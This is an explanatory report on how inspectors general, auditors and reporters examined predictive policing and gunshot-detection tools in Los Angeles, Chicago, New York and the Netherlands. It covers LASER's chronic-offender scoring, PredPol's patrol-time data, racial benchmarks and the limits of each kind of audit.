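# What police inspectors general learned from auditing predictive policing tools

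## Predictive policing tools and the officials who audit them

Predictive policing software uses past records to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved in it. Police in Los Angeles began using such software in 2011, followed by Chicago police in 2012 and Dutch police in 2015. A commander or patrol officer receives the forecast as a map or a list and decides what to do with it. From 2019 on, officials outside the police chain of command examined such programs in Los Angeles, Chicago, New York and the Netherlands.

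A place-based tool marks locations for extra patrol. PredPol, a commercial program, is a simple example. According to the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), the software uses ten years of records on the type, place, date and time of crimes to calculate where thieves are most likely to steal or break into cars over the next 12 hours. It marks those spots as red boxes on a map, and officers drive to them between radio calls so that people see a police car there. PredPol uses no information about individuals.

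A person-based tool scores or lists individuals. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), a research team at the Illinois Institute of Technology calculated the scores for Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which estimated how likely a person was to become the victim or the offender in a shooting within 18 months. The team used facts such as the person's age at the latest arrest, past shootings in which the person was the victim, and weapons arrests. The team's records had no names, and the police then matched the scores back to people.

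Auditors need different evidence for place-based and person-based tools. A box on a map affects the people inside it while a patrol car is there, so auditing it requires vehicle-location data. A named person's score can appear in an arrest report or affect a charging decision, so auditing it requires individual files.

Gunshot detection systems identify possible gunfire that has just happened, rather than forecasting crime. By 2021, police in more than 100 US cities had ShotSpotter, a network of acoustic sensors. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), an algorithm flags noises that resemble gunfire and estimates their source from the time and angle at which the sound reaches several sensors. A company employee then listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police.

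Yet an auditor has to ask much the same things about an alert as about a forecast, because both send officers to a place where perhaps nobody called them. Was the output right? What did the officers do when they arrived? Is anyone safer for it, and why do some neighborhoods have sensors and others none? In Chicago the work even overlapped: analysts in police centers that also handled crime forecasting passed the alerts on to the dispatchers. One thing is easier with gunshots. Officers who reach a real shooting may find casings or a victim, whereas a correct forecast of a burglary that a patrol car then deters leaves no trace at all. (Finding no casings does not prove that nobody fired, of course.)

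### Inspectors general and their neighbors

An inspector general is an official who examines a public body from outside its chain of command and reports findings, usually without power to order changes. Chicago's inspector general can subpoena documents but, as the Daily Herald reported, cannot change or end a city program. The New York City Charter gives the inspector general for the police a similar role. The annual report in the Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2026) lists the duties as investigating, reviewing, studying and auditing the police department's work, making recommendations, and publishing how often the police refused access to information in closed or long-running investigations. The police may reject the recommendations.

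Judges can order a government to stop using a program, which inspectors general cannot do, but judges can rule only on the law and only in cases that someone brings. In 2020 a Dutch court ruled that SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud, violated European privacy rules, and the government had to stop using it (NL Times, 2023). An inspector general can examine a lawful program and show that nobody is running it properly, which is rarely a question for a court.

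A regulator, such as the Dutch data protection authority, applies binding rules to a whole class of bodies and can penalize those that break them. Some other officials have a single power of this sort. Brad Lander, as New York City's comptroller (the elected official who audits city agencies and registers their contracts), refused in February 2025 to register the police department's renewed ShotSpotter contract. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025), he refused because the company had tried to add an option for an extra year that the city's procurement rules did not permit, and whether ShotSpotter worked was not a factor.

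Internal auditors work for the organization they examine and answer to its leadership. They may see more than any outsider, and the leadership can act on their advice at once or shelve it. According to the Algorithm Register entry *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, the Dutch police decided after one of their own regular evaluations to phase out that place-based tool from December 1, 2025.

A national audit office examines all of central government and reports to parliament. The Netherlands Court of Audit, for example, checks whether ministries and agencies carry out policy economically, efficiently and effectively. Its *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) covered nine algorithms from nine organizations. Staff selected the algorithms based on their impact on citizens and businesses and the risk of irresponsible use. The sample included the police's Crime Anticipation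 System and software that assesses passport photographs and housing benefits. An office with such a broad remit can give one police tool only limited attention, whereas an inspector general for the police returns to the same department every year.

The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security is led by an inspector-general, but it supervises an entire sector, from justice to migration, not only the police. Its first investigation of algorithms, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026; "Risky Use of Algorithms"), examined the probation service, whose main tool, OxRec, closely resembles Chicago's models. OxRec uses 13 characteristics, including age and drug abuse, to estimate how likely a suspect or convicted person is to reoffend within one or two years.

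### Audits, evaluations and compliance reviews

Suppose a town's police buy a program that marks ten blocks every evening for burglary patrol. A town law requires them to publish a policy on how they use it, and department rules require officers to spend 15 minutes in each marked block.

In a compliance review, an official checks whether the police have met the terms of the law. A program might pass because its policy is on the town's website and covers every required heading. An audit is an outsider's check of how a program works in practice, against its own rules or a stated standard. The same program would fail an audit if the auditor compared officers' logs with location data from their cars and found that they had spent the required 15 minutes in only two of ten blocks.

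An evaluation tests whether a program causes its intended result, here fewer burglaries. For comparison, the researchers randomly leave half of the marked blocks off the officers' list each evening, then count burglaries in both halves. They find no difference. Because the audit showed that officers hardly ever went where the program sent them, the evaluators have learned almost nothing about the forecasts, though the result on its own looks like proof that the software is useless. If the auditor had found a car in every listed block for the full 15 minutes, the same result would be strong evidence against the tool.

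Researchers tested PredPol in three Los Angeles districts and in Kent, England, by comparing patrols at places picked by the software with patrols at places picked by crime analysts. According to a summary by the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General, patrols at the software's locations cut expected crime by 7.4 percent, twice the reduction from the analysts' choices. For ShotSpotter, the Chicago Office of Inspector General cited a 2020 study of St. Louis by Dennis Mares and Emily Blackburn, who found 80 percent more police responses to reported gunshots after the sensors were installed, but no significant reduction in crime attributable to the sensors. Both offices reported such studies as background, then examined how their own city's police were using the tool.

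### Access, independence and measurement

Access is one of three conditions that decide what an overseer can find out and say. It covers the records, staff, data and models that an auditor is allowed to see and can in fact obtain. An auditor may be allowed to see something and still be unable to obtain it. During the audit for the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, the police told the auditors that ShotSpotter does not disclose the exact location of its sensors to the department, so even an auditor with an unlimited right to search police files would not have found the locations there. Without access, an overseer can repeat what a department publishes about itself and point out contradictions in it, but cannot test whether it is true.

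An auditor is independent to the extent that its appointment, funding, choice of subject and right to publish are free from the control of the body it audits. An auditor without independence may see everything and still be unable to investigate awkward questions or publish the answers. Even when its report is favorable, readers cannot tell whether the program had no faults or the auditor had to keep quiet about them. A lack of independence does not make a result false. Studies credited Operation LASER, a Los Angeles police program against gun violence, with a fall in homicides. Their figures may be right, but Justice & Security Strategies, the research firm that produced them, had also helped the police design the program.

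Measurement means the records and comparisons an auditor needs to turn observations into findings. If officers in the imaginary town made 12 arrests in the marked blocks last month, the auditor needs a denominator, the total used to calculate a rate, because 12 arrests in 20 visits is a much higher rate than 12 in 2,000. The auditor also needs a benchmark for comparison, such as arrests in similar blocks that the program left unmarked. Crediting the tool with an effect requires the counterfactual, what would have happened without the program. An overseer who lacks these things can describe a program and report that the records are missing, but cannot say whether the program works or whom it burdens more than others. More access does not help if the records were never kept.

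### The audits

The table shows who examined each tool and what they wanted to know. The POST Act is a New York City law that requires the police to publish a policy for each surveillance technology they use. The inspector general's assessments under it are closer to compliance reviews than to audits of practice. The Criminal Group Database is the New York police's list of people they link to gangs and similar groups. It lists individuals, as a person-based tool does, but makes no forecast.

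| Place and year | Auditor | Tool | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, 2019 | Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General | Operation LASER (places and persons), PredPol (places), ELUCD (opinion surveys) | What are the programs' goals, how do they operate in fact, and how might they affect people and communities? |
| Chicago, 2020 | Chicago Office of Inspector General | Strategic Subject List and its successor, the Crime and Victimization Risk Model (persons) | What should police learn from these models before anyone builds another? |
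| Chicago, 2021 | Chicago Office of Inspector General | ShotSpotter (gunshot detection) | What comes of police responses to the alerts? |
| Netherlands, 2022 | Netherlands Court of Audit | Crime Anticipation System (places), one of nine government algorithms | Does the algorithm meet a set of basic requirements? |
| Netherlands, 2026 | Inspectorate of Justice and Security, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* | OxRec and three tools for sexual offenses (persons), in the probation service | Does the probation service use algorithms responsibly? |
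| New York, 2022 to 2024 | New York City Department of Investigation | Surveillance technologies under the POST Act | Do the police comply with the act? |
| New York, 2023 and 2025 | New York City Department of Investigation | Criminal Group Database | How do the police run the database, and have they since carried out the recommendations that they accepted? |
| New York, 2024 | New York City Comptroller | ShotSpotter | Did the police monitor the program and check its invoices properly, and did the sensors stand where shootings were most frequent? |

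Chicago's inspector general opened the ShotSpotter inquiry on the office's own initiative, under powers in the municipal code. The 2020 Chicago advisory focused on lessons for later programs because the police had already shut down their risk models on November 1, 2019. The Dutch government had no set of basic requirements for algorithms, so the Dutch Court of Audit had to draw one up before its audit, which it did in 2021 in consultation with government organizations.

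The Los Angeles review grew out of a public dispute. On July 24, 2018, the Board of Police Commissioners, the civilian board that oversees the Los Angeles Police Department, held a special meeting on data-driven policing. The speakers were police commanders, the inspector general's office, the American Civil Liberties Union of Southern California and the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a local campaign group. The discussion covered forecasting, license plate readers and video systems, along with community concerns about them. On August 14, the commissioners adopted a motion directing the inspector general to review three programs: LASER, PredPol and ELUCD.

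LASER was the largest of the three tasks because it combined patrol zones with a list of named "chronic offenders." After the July meeting, the department told its stations to stop entering data on the people listed, and in August it suspended that part of the program. The inspectors, who reported on March 12, 2019, therefore worked mostly from the records of a list no longer in use.

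## Whom a tool selects: the Los Angeles list of chronic offenders

The Los Angeles police started Operation LASER, with its list of chronic offenders, in September 2011 in Newton, one of the 21 Areas into which the department divides the city. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance, the federal agency that paid for most of LASER, the planners picked Newton because it had long ranked among the city's three worst Areas for shootings and had more than 40 active gangs. By 2018 LASER had spread to 16 Areas.

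The planners compared the program to surgery. Officers would pick out violent repeat offenders and gang members and remove them from a neighborhood, presumably by arresting them, without flooding the streets with police. Over the years the aim shifted toward warning people that the police were watching them. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General pointed out that this makes success hard to define, since an arrest that succeeds in removing someone also looks like a failure to deter them.

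### From the day's reports to a list of twelve

In each Area, a small team of analysts, both officers and civilians, began by reading the arrest reports, incident reports and field interview cards that came in each day. A field interview card is an officer's record of stopping or talking to someone, whether or not an arrest followed. The analysts looked for anything to do with violence or guns and picked out the people who seemed most relevant.

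The next steps appear in the Los Angeles Police Department's *Chronic Offenders* (2017), a two-page checklist that the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition obtained through a public records lawsuit. For each person set aside, an analyst did a "work-up" by searching Palantir, a commercial program that lets police search many separate databases at once. The analyst looked up the person's arrests, gang membership, parole or probation status and police contacts, and gave points for each. The 12 people with the most points went on the Area's list, and another five to ten became back-ups. The analyst then asked detectives and gang units whether anyone on the list was in custody or already the target of another unit. Finally, the Area's commanding officer approved the names and assigned each to a team.

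Sources describe the software's role in this differently, though the accounts may differ mostly in wording. The Intercept (2018) described Palantir's software as creating the score. According to the checklist, the analyst adds up the points, and in The Appeal's *The LAPD Has a New Surveillance Formula, Powered by Palantir*, a Palantir spokesperson said that people, not the software, choose and vet the names. The software clearly saved time, since the police said that a bulletin that used to take an hour now took about five minutes.

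The bulletin was a one-page profile with the person's photograph, address, nickname, arrest history, gang affiliation, cars and latest police contacts. Officers were to see it at roll call and could open it on the computer in the patrol car. In 2011 the City Attorney's Office approved a warning for the page stating that the person was not wanted and that the bulletin alone was not grounds to detain or arrest anyone.

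Once someone was on the list, officers could send them a letter saying that the police knew about them, or knock on their door and tell whoever was at home. They could also check for outstanding warrants or breaches of parole or probation. Supervisors could read three or four names aloud at roll call and tell patrol officers to look out for them. According to the checklist, officers "may stop them, do a field interview, and let them go." Analysts reviewed the list every week, and when someone on it went to jail, a back-up took that person's place.

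An officer who stopped a listed person and filled in a card could add to that person's score. Each Area had to keep at least 12 names on its list, whether it was quiet or violent. Analysts ranked people against others in the same Area, with no minimum score for being listed.

### The points, before and after 2017

The police changed two of the five scoring rules in 2017. The table shows how a hypothetical 40-year-old man scores under both versions. He belongs to a gang and is on probation. Police arrested him eight years ago, when he had a handgun, and five years ago for robbery. Officers have recorded four "quality" contacts with him in the last two years.

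| Factor | Original rule | 2017 rule | His points, original rule | His points, 2017 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gang member | 5 points | 5 points | 5 | 5 |
| On parole or probation | 5 points | 5 points | 5 | 5 |
| Guns | 5 points for any earlier arrest with a handgun | 5 points for each incident involving a gun in the last two years | 5 | 0 |
| Violent crime | 5 points for any violent crime on record | 5 points for each violent-crime arrest in the last two years | 5 | 0 |
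| "Quality" police contacts | 1 point each, last two years | 1 point each, last two years | 4 | 4 |
| Total | | | 24 | 14 |

Suppose he competes for the last place on the list with a man of 22 who has no gang ties and is not on probation. Police have arrested the younger man twice in the past year for robbery with a handgun, and he has three quality contacts. Under the original rules the younger man gets 13 points and the older man 24, so the older man takes the place. Under the 2017 rules the younger man gets 23 points and the older man 14, so the younger man takes it. He seems a better choice for a program against current gun violence, since the older man is not known to have done anything violent for five years.

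The change also weakened the link between the score and police contacts. Under the original rules, the four yes-or-no facts added up to at most 20 points, so every point above 20 came from a police contact. Among people who had all four, the person whom officers had stopped most often ranked first. Even after 2017, five contacts added as many points as an arrest for a violent crime. The Appeal found an unredacted early work-up online for a person whom officers had stopped twice in a day on four separate days within six weeks. If all those stops counted, they added eight points.

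Whether these contacts counted depended on the meaning of "quality," which nobody had written down. Police staff told the inspector general's office that a contact was of quality if the officer's notes on the card indicated that a gun was involved. The checklist did not include this condition. It also did not specify which offenses were violent crimes, whether a person who merely possessed a gun had "used" it, how to establish that someone was in a gang, or what to do about arrests that prosecutors had rejected. These gaps could easily determine who went on the list. If prosecutors rejected one of the younger man's two robbery cases and the analyst left it out, his score would drop ten points to 13, one below the older man's.

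### Whom the analysts listed

The inspector general's staff asked for every document on the program and received two short ones. They then visited eight Areas that had been running LASER for more than two years, two from each of the city's four bureaus, and asked staff there how they chose people for the list.

Two of the eight Areas did not use the points. Five took names from patrol officers or detectives by word of mouth, and three of those five calculated the points only after choosing someone, so that they could enter the person in the database. Three Areas listed people whose only arrests were for property crimes. Follow-up varied as much. Four of the eight sent letters, and one told patrol officers to try to contact the people on its list every day, while two did nothing after listing them.

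The inspectors found the analysts open and careful, and thought that many had good reasons for using their own criteria. Analysts in an Area with many burglaries might well want to track burglars. But a person listed for burglary would then be subject to a program that the public and federal funders understood to be about guns and violence, and no one at headquarters was checking the analysts' choices.

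When the police stopped using the database in August 2018, it listed 637 people, 234 marked active and 403 inactive. Staff marked people active or inactive by ticking a box and recorded no date, so no one could tell how long a person had been on the list. The inspectors counted the points and found that 112 people, 37 active and 75 inactive, had a total of zero. Most likely officers had suggested these names and nobody had added up the points, so a zero does not mean that the person was harmless. So the formula apparently played no part in choosing more than one in six of the people listed.

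Only 255 entries had points broken down by category. Of those 255 people, 44 percent had zero or one arrest for a violent crime, and about half had no gun arrest. These figures are striking for a list of a city's most active violent offenders, but the 44 percent may be too high. The inspectors calculated the number of arrests by dividing the points by five. The original rules gave five points for a violent record of any length, so anyone scored under them would appear to have a single arrest. The 34 people with no violent-crime points are therefore firmer evidence than the 78 with five. One person had enough points for 18 violent-crime arrests, which is hard to fit into two years and suggests that some analysts were counting further back than the 2017 rule allowed.

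Finally, the inspectors examined 101 active entries, taking the two highest and three lowest scores in each Area, or fewer where an Area had too few active names. They compared the points with the bulletins and other records, although the police could supply no bulletin for 42 of the people. Some of the people were in custody and so should not have been on the list. Others had arrests only for non-violent crimes, or scores that seemed too high or too low. Because the inspectors chose extreme scores, where mistakes are most likely, these cases can't be used to estimate how common mistakes were in the whole database. A random sample of the same size would have allowed such an estimate.

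### What happened to the people on the list

Officers were supposed to record in the database whatever they did about each person. The inspector general's office read and classified all 2,250 entries.

| What the entry described | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| An arrest | 34% |
| An attempt to contact the person or check on parole or probation | 20% |
| A traffic or pedestrian stop | 14% |
| News about the person, such as a release date | 10% |
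| An attempt to watch the person | 9% |
| A letter | 7% |

In about 70 percent of the attempts to contact or watch someone, officers reported that they could not find the person. In 79 entries they described the failure in what looked like stock phrases, so they may not have looked very hard. Almost 30 percent of the people in the database had no entries. Even for the 14 people with the most entries, 20 or more each, the inspectors could trace only 12 face-to-face contacts to the program.

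The inspectors concluded from this that the program's direct impact on most people seemed limited. For about half of all entries, however, they could not tell whether LASER was the reason for what officers had done. This uncertainty covered most of the arrests and stops, which made up 48 percent of the entries, or about 1,080 events. Analysts had copied some arrests from other police records to keep the file up to date, while others may have happened because an officer had seen the bulletin. The inspectors could therefore rule out a large effect only for milder actions, such as letters and failed visits, and could not determine how many people the program had sent to jail.

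The inspectors also searched for complaints and uses of force. They found one complaint that seemed to arise from a person being on the list and one lower-level use of force connected with the list. The low number of complaints is weak evidence that the list did little harm, because people who didn't know they were on it couldn't complain about it, and half of the Areas the inspectors visited sent no letters.

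### Arrests as a benchmark for race

The database had no field for race, so the inspector general's staff looked up each active person. Of 233 people (one of the 234 entries was a duplicate), 124 were Latino and 72 were Black, together 84 percent. The staff compared this with the department's 82,808 arrests for homicide, rape, robbery and aggravated assault from 2012 to 2018, of which Latino and Black people accounted for 83 percent.

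| | Active chronic offenders | Violent-crime arrests, 2012–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Latino | 53.2% | 49% |
| Black | 30.9% | 34% |
| White | 14.6% | 12% |
| Other | 1.3% | 5% |

On these figures, analysts did not select Latino and Black people out of proportion to their share of violent-crime arrests. Courthouse News left out that comparison when it reported the audit's finding that almost 80 percent of the active list were Black and Latino men. Both numbers are correct, but whether 84 percent is a sign of discrimination depends on what it is compared with, and the audit's choice of violent-crime arrests has some merit.

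The program was meant to find violent offenders, so the natural comparison group is people arrested for violence. Comparing the list with all the city's residents would mix differences in who gets arrested with differences in whom the analysts pick, and LASER was responsible only for the analysts' choices. Arrests for serious violence are also a more reliable guide to who commits the crime than arrests for drug possession, because there is usually a victim who reports the crime and describes the attacker. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics compared arrests nationwide in 2018 with what victims told its survey, and found that police had arrested White and Black people for serious nonfatal violence in proportion to their involvement in those crimes.

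The same check gives reason to doubt that arrests reflect offending among Latinos, the largest group on the Los Angeles list. Nationally, Latinos made up 21 percent of people arrested for serious nonfatal violence but 12 percent of the offenders in such crimes reported to police. Some of the gap may exist because victims do not always know an attacker's ethnicity. These figures are national, so the gap in Los Angeles may be smaller or larger.

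Critics of the program objected to the basis of the comparison. The police emphasized that analysts did not use race in the formula. According to KFI AM 640's *LAPD Chief to Outline New Data Policies* (2019), members of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition told the police commissioners that using parole status and gang membership had the same effect, because Latino and Black people are a large share of both groups. Jamie Garcia, an activist with the coalition, told WOSU Public Media (2018) that officers stop more people where there are more patrols, so people in heavily patrolled neighborhoods collect more points. A police official named Kato took the opposite view. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor interviewed for CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence making racial profiling worse?*, argued that police who build a system on past practice without much thought will tend to repeat that practice. If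 these critics are right, arrests are a poor basis for comparison, because the patrols that fill the list also produce some of the arrests, so the two could match even if both were skewed.

The critics' argument is stronger for contacts and gang labels than for arrests for robbery or murder. Arrests for serious violence would be the right benchmark if everyone on the list had such arrests, but the audit itself found that 34 of the 255 people with detailed scores had none and that some Areas had listed people for property crimes. For these people, the audit compared the list with the pool that analysts should have used, not the one they did use.

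There is a further difficulty, which arises from the rule of 12 names per Area. Imagine a city with two Areas. In the busy one police make 900 arrests for violence, 90 percent of them of Latino or Black people, and in the quiet one 100 arrests, 50 percent of them of Latino or Black people. Across the city the share is 86 percent. If each Area lists ten people in proportion to its own arrests, the combined list has nine Latino or Black people from the busy Area and five from the quiet one, which is 70 percent. A list with 86 percent would match the citywide arrests almost exactly, and yet the analysts would have picked far too many Latino and Black people in at least one of the Areas. The real Areas did not all list the same number of people, so it is hard to say how large this effect was in Los Angeles. The inspectors published the racial breakdown only for the city as a whole. A comparison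 Area by Area would have settled it, and they had the records to make one. (They also counted arrests and not people, so a man arrested six times appears six times in the benchmark.)

A more direct test would have been to use the written rules to score everyone whom the analysts had set aside for a work-up, then compare each Area's 12 highest scorers with the 12 people it listed. If the listed group contained more Black or Latino people, the analysts' departures from the rules would be at fault. If both groups were equally skewed, the critics' objection would be to the formula itself. The police seem to have taken that objection seriously. In early 2019, before the chief ended LASER altogether, they were drafting a revised program that would drop gang membership and police contacts from the selection and stop requiring a fixed number of names.

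### A precedent: the state's audit of CalGang

Three years earlier, the California State Auditor had done a fuller version of the inspectors' file check on a different police list, CalGang. Police agencies across California share this database, which held more than 150,000 suspected gang members and associates at the end of 2015. An agency can usually enter a person who meets two of ten criteria, such as having gang tattoos or admitting membership, and must keep the document that supports each. For *The CalGang Criminal Intelligence System* (2016), the auditors selected 25 people from each of four agencies, including the Los Angeles police, and searched arrest reports and field notes for evidence of the 563 criteria recorded for them. The evidence was missing or inadequate for 131 criteria (23 percent). Thirteen of the 100 people should not have been in the database.

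Some entries contradicted the agencies' own records. The Sonoma County sheriff's office had entered a man partly because he had admitted during a jail interview that he belonged to a gang. The interview record shows that he said he was not currently a member and asked not to be housed with that gang. Across the whole database, 42 people were under a year old when police entered them, according to their recorded birth dates, and 28 of them were entered for "admitting to being gang members." The Los Angeles police lacked support for 48 of 213 criteria and for including two of the 25 people reviewed. Of the four agencies, only Los Angeles generally had a supervisor review entries beforehand, but its share of unsupported criteria was about the same as the others'.

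Gang membership was worth five points on the chronic offender list, but the checklist did not specify how analysts should establish it. If they relied on CalGang, or on the same field notes, some of those points had no supporting evidence. The state auditors acknowledged that they accepted an officer's written claim that a tattoo or jacket was gang-related. Their file check could therefore find entries without a source, but not recorded observations that were mistaken or dishonest.

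To reach these findings, the state auditors and the Los Angeles inspectors needed the written rule, the names of the people selected and the file on each person, so that they could check whether the rule would have selected them. They did not need source code, and they calculated nothing more complex than percentages. An auditor can do much the same when the formula is secret. If the police have decided that officers should visit only people with a score above some level, anyone with the scores and the list of visits can look for people below it, without knowing how the software calculated the scores. If the police have never written the rule down, as with "quality" contacts, the auditor can report that.

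## What officers did with the predictions: patrol time in Los Angeles

PredPol and the other half of LASER marked places instead of people. For each place, the Los Angeles police have a count of reported crimes and a log of "dosage," their term for the time patrol cars spent there.

With those two records, an auditor can check whether the map is accurate, whether officers follow it, and whether crime falls as a result. These questions are easy to confuse. For example, software could correctly mark the ten blocks where burglars will strike each night, but if officers leave the printout in the roll call room, the town will have as many burglaries as it would have had without the software. If a new captain then makes everyone follow the map, and the burglars see patrol cars on all ten blocks and go home, crime will fall. The forecasts will then be scored as wrong because the crime reports show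 no burglaries on those blocks.

An auditor can therefore test the predictions' accuracy only in places where the police did not go, and their effect on crime only where they did, so both tests require knowing where the patrol cars were.

Police in Kent, England, introduced PredPol in 2013 and later dropped it. According to the BBC's *Kent Police stop using crime predicting software*, Superintendent John Phillips said that PredPol had a good record of predicting where crimes were likely, but that it was harder to show that the police had used its predictions to reduce crime.

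### Drawing the maps

Analysts drew the LASER zones themselves, using a method that assumes the next shootings will happen where the last ones did. They mapped violent and gun-related crimes in colors ranging from white, for an isolated incident, to scarlet, for a dense cluster. They then drew a box around the densest clusters, favoring busy commercial streets. The Area's commanding officer could approve, reject or resize the box. Each zone stayed in force for at least nine months, after which the police might keep it if crime there was still high, or replace it if crime had dropped. By December 2018, 14 Areas had a total of 40 zones.

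PredPol issued its boxes, each 500 by 500 feet, for 12 hours at a time. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, described the method, which resembles a model of earthquakes. An earthquake makes aftershocks nearby more likely, and a car break-in makes another on the same block more likely. The software gives each box *n* an expected rate of crime at time *t*:

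$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_i \theta\,\omega\,e^{-\omega(t - t_i)}$$

Here μ is the box's long-run crime rate. Each past crime in the box, at time *t*ᵢ, adds risk that fades over time. Each crime triggers θ more on average, and ω is the rate at which the added risk fades. Suppose a box normally has 0.02 thefts a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day. A theft yesterday adds about 0.018, so the rate almost doubles, while a theft a month ago adds only 0.001. The software ranks the boxes by this rate and puts the top 20 on the map.

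In practice, the long-run crime rate seems to have mostly determined where PredPol placed its boxes. In Southwest Area, 97 percent of the algorithm's boxes reappeared on the next day's map and 62 percent were still there a month later, compared with 27 and 3 percent of the boxes that a crime analyst picked. PredPol's map was more like a set of LASER zones than its daily updates suggest.

### Accuracy, where nobody was patrolling

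The inspector general did not test whether the boxes were in the right places, but cited a trial by Mohler and colleagues that had. The Los Angeles part of the trial ran from November 2011 to January 2013. Every day the algorithm and a crime analyst each picked 20 boxes at a time, and a random draw decided which map the officers got. The maps looked alike, and neither the officers nor their commanders knew there were two kinds.

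Nobody sent cars to the boxes on the map that lost the draw, so those boxes could be used to test the predictions without the effect of directed patrols. In Southwest, 4.7 percent of burglaries and car crimes fell in the algorithm's unused boxes, compared with 2.1 percent in the analyst's. Boxes placed at random would have contained about 1 percent. In two districts of Kent, where officers saw neither map, the algorithm's boxes contained 1.4 times as many crimes as the analyst's in one district and 1.7 times as many in the other.

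Two of the paper's seven authors had co-founded PredPol and three sat on its advisory board, as they disclosed in the acknowledgements. The other two worked for the Los Angeles and Kent police.

Reporters with no such stake checked how police used the predictions in Plainfield, New Jersey. For The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), they had forecasts for 38 places, which the company had left on an unsecured server. Only Plainfield's police supplied records of patrol time in the predicted boxes over a long enough period. The records looked incomplete until officials explained that the department had bought the software but hardly ever used it. From February to December 2018, the software produced 23,760 forecasts. Patrol cars were in the right box at the right time for 129 of them, which officials said was a coincidence.

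The reporters excluded those 129 and compared the other 23,631 with crime reports. To be generous, they enlarged each box to 600 by 600 feet. Of the 5,722 forecasts of robbery or aggravated assault, 32 (0.6 percent) came true. The rate for burglary was 0.1 percent.

These rates are low partly because the forecasts far outnumbered the crimes. People reported only 139 robberies and aggravated assaults in the period, so even a perfect forecaster issuing 5,722 forecasts would have seen about 2.4 percent come true, or slightly more where boxes overlapped. The share of crimes correctly predicted is a fairer measure. It was 20 of 139, or 14 percent, for robbery and aggravated assault, and 34 of 336, or 10 percent, for all the crime types the software covered.

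The Markup judged the software's predictions slightly better than throwing darts at a map, but for robbery and assault they were probably much better. The software issued about 19 robbery and assault forecasts a day. Even if all 19 boxes had applied around the clock without overlapping, they would have covered roughly 4 percent of a city of six square miles, and 14 percent of those crimes fell inside them. By the same calculation, the burglary boxes covered up to 7 percent of the city and contained 7 percent of the burglaries, so random placement may have done as well.

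Without the software, a police department would rely on its officers' knowledge of where crime happens rather than pick places at random. Ana Lalley, police chief of Elgin, Illinois, which used the software and gave it up, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many officers believed they could make similar predictions from experience. Buyers therefore need to know whether the software predicts better than officers do, and the trial in Los Angeles and Kent came closest to testing that.

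Both tests also counted only crimes that somebody reported. Nationally, 41 percent of victims of violent crime told the police, and White victims did so less often than Black or Hispanic victims. Software that learns from such reports will predict too little crime in White neighborhoods, and scoring it against the same reports cannot reveal the error. An earlier analysis, The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), found that neighborhoods with few forecasts tended to be whiter and better off, and that many went years without one. Except in Plainfield, The Markup's reporters could not tell whether officers had followed the forecasts.

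### Parked cars in the LASER zones

Most Los Angeles patrol cars carry a locator that uploads their position, and Palantir's software counted the time they spent inside a zone. Officers in the other cars had to log the time on the car's computer. The total for 2018 was 138,498 hours.

The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General found that 51 percent of those hours came from cars marked "not in service," meaning parked and empty. The department defended counting them, arguing that even a parked police car can deter crime, which is plausible on a shopping street. But three Areas, Hollenbeck, Southwest and Hollywood, accounted for three-quarters of the not-in-service hours, and each had a zone containing a police facility. Hollenbeck alone logged 147 hours a day, equivalent to about six cars parked in its three zones around the clock. Up to about a third of the city's dosage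 seems to have come from cars parked at or in police buildings.

Without the parked cars, 67,529 hours remained, or 4.6 hours a day for each zone. Officers coded 39 percent of this time as "at scene," which generally means they were answering a call and would have gone there even without a zone. Another 14 percent, a little over half an hour per zone per day, was for activity that officers started themselves, such as stops and extra patrol.

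Dosage, as the police measured it, was partly a result of crime. A shooting in a zone brings several cars for several hours, which raises the dosage. A plot of dosage against crime will therefore show the two rising together, even if patrols deter some crimes. The inspectors praised the dashboard as well designed, but hardly anyone using it would notice this effect.

### PredPol's two totals, and a month of visits

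The department had two main systems for counting PredPol dosage. PredPol's own site used the locators. Palantir's dashboard, which the department mainly used, relied on officers typing one status code when they entered a box and another when they left. The dashboard kept counting dosage if an officer forgot the second code, and counted none if the officer forgot the first.

According to Palantir, dosage (patrol time) in PredPol boxes rose 41 percent from 2017 to 2018, to 28,264 hours, while vehicle-related crime fell 3 percent. But the two systems recorded very different hours. In Devonshire Area, Palantir recorded 3,877 hours for the year and PredPol recorded 901, while in Harbor, Palantir recorded 9 and PredPol recorded 373. Because the discrepancies went in both directions, the inspectors could not correct the figures by a fixed ratio, and they dropped their plan to compare dosage and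 crime by quarter and Area. The 41 percent rise might mean that officers patrolled the boxes more, or that more of them remembered to type the code.

The inspectors then downloaded records of every visit in January 2019 from PredPol's site. Patrol cars had made 24,247 visits to 1,359 boxes and spent about 1,293 hours there, an average of 3.2 minutes per visit. But 56 percent of the visits lasted 30 seconds or less, and about 74 percent lasted no more than a minute. The next table shows the most time each group of visits could have taken. For example, the 13,645 visits of 30 seconds or less took at most 114 hours in total.

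| Length of visit | Visits | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds or less | 13,645 | at most 114 hours |
| 31 seconds to 1 minute | 4,206 | at most 70 hours |
| 1 to 5 minutes | 4,419 | at most 368 hours |
| 5 to 10 minutes | 656 | at most 109 hours |
| More than 10 minutes | 1,321 | the rest, at least 632 hours |

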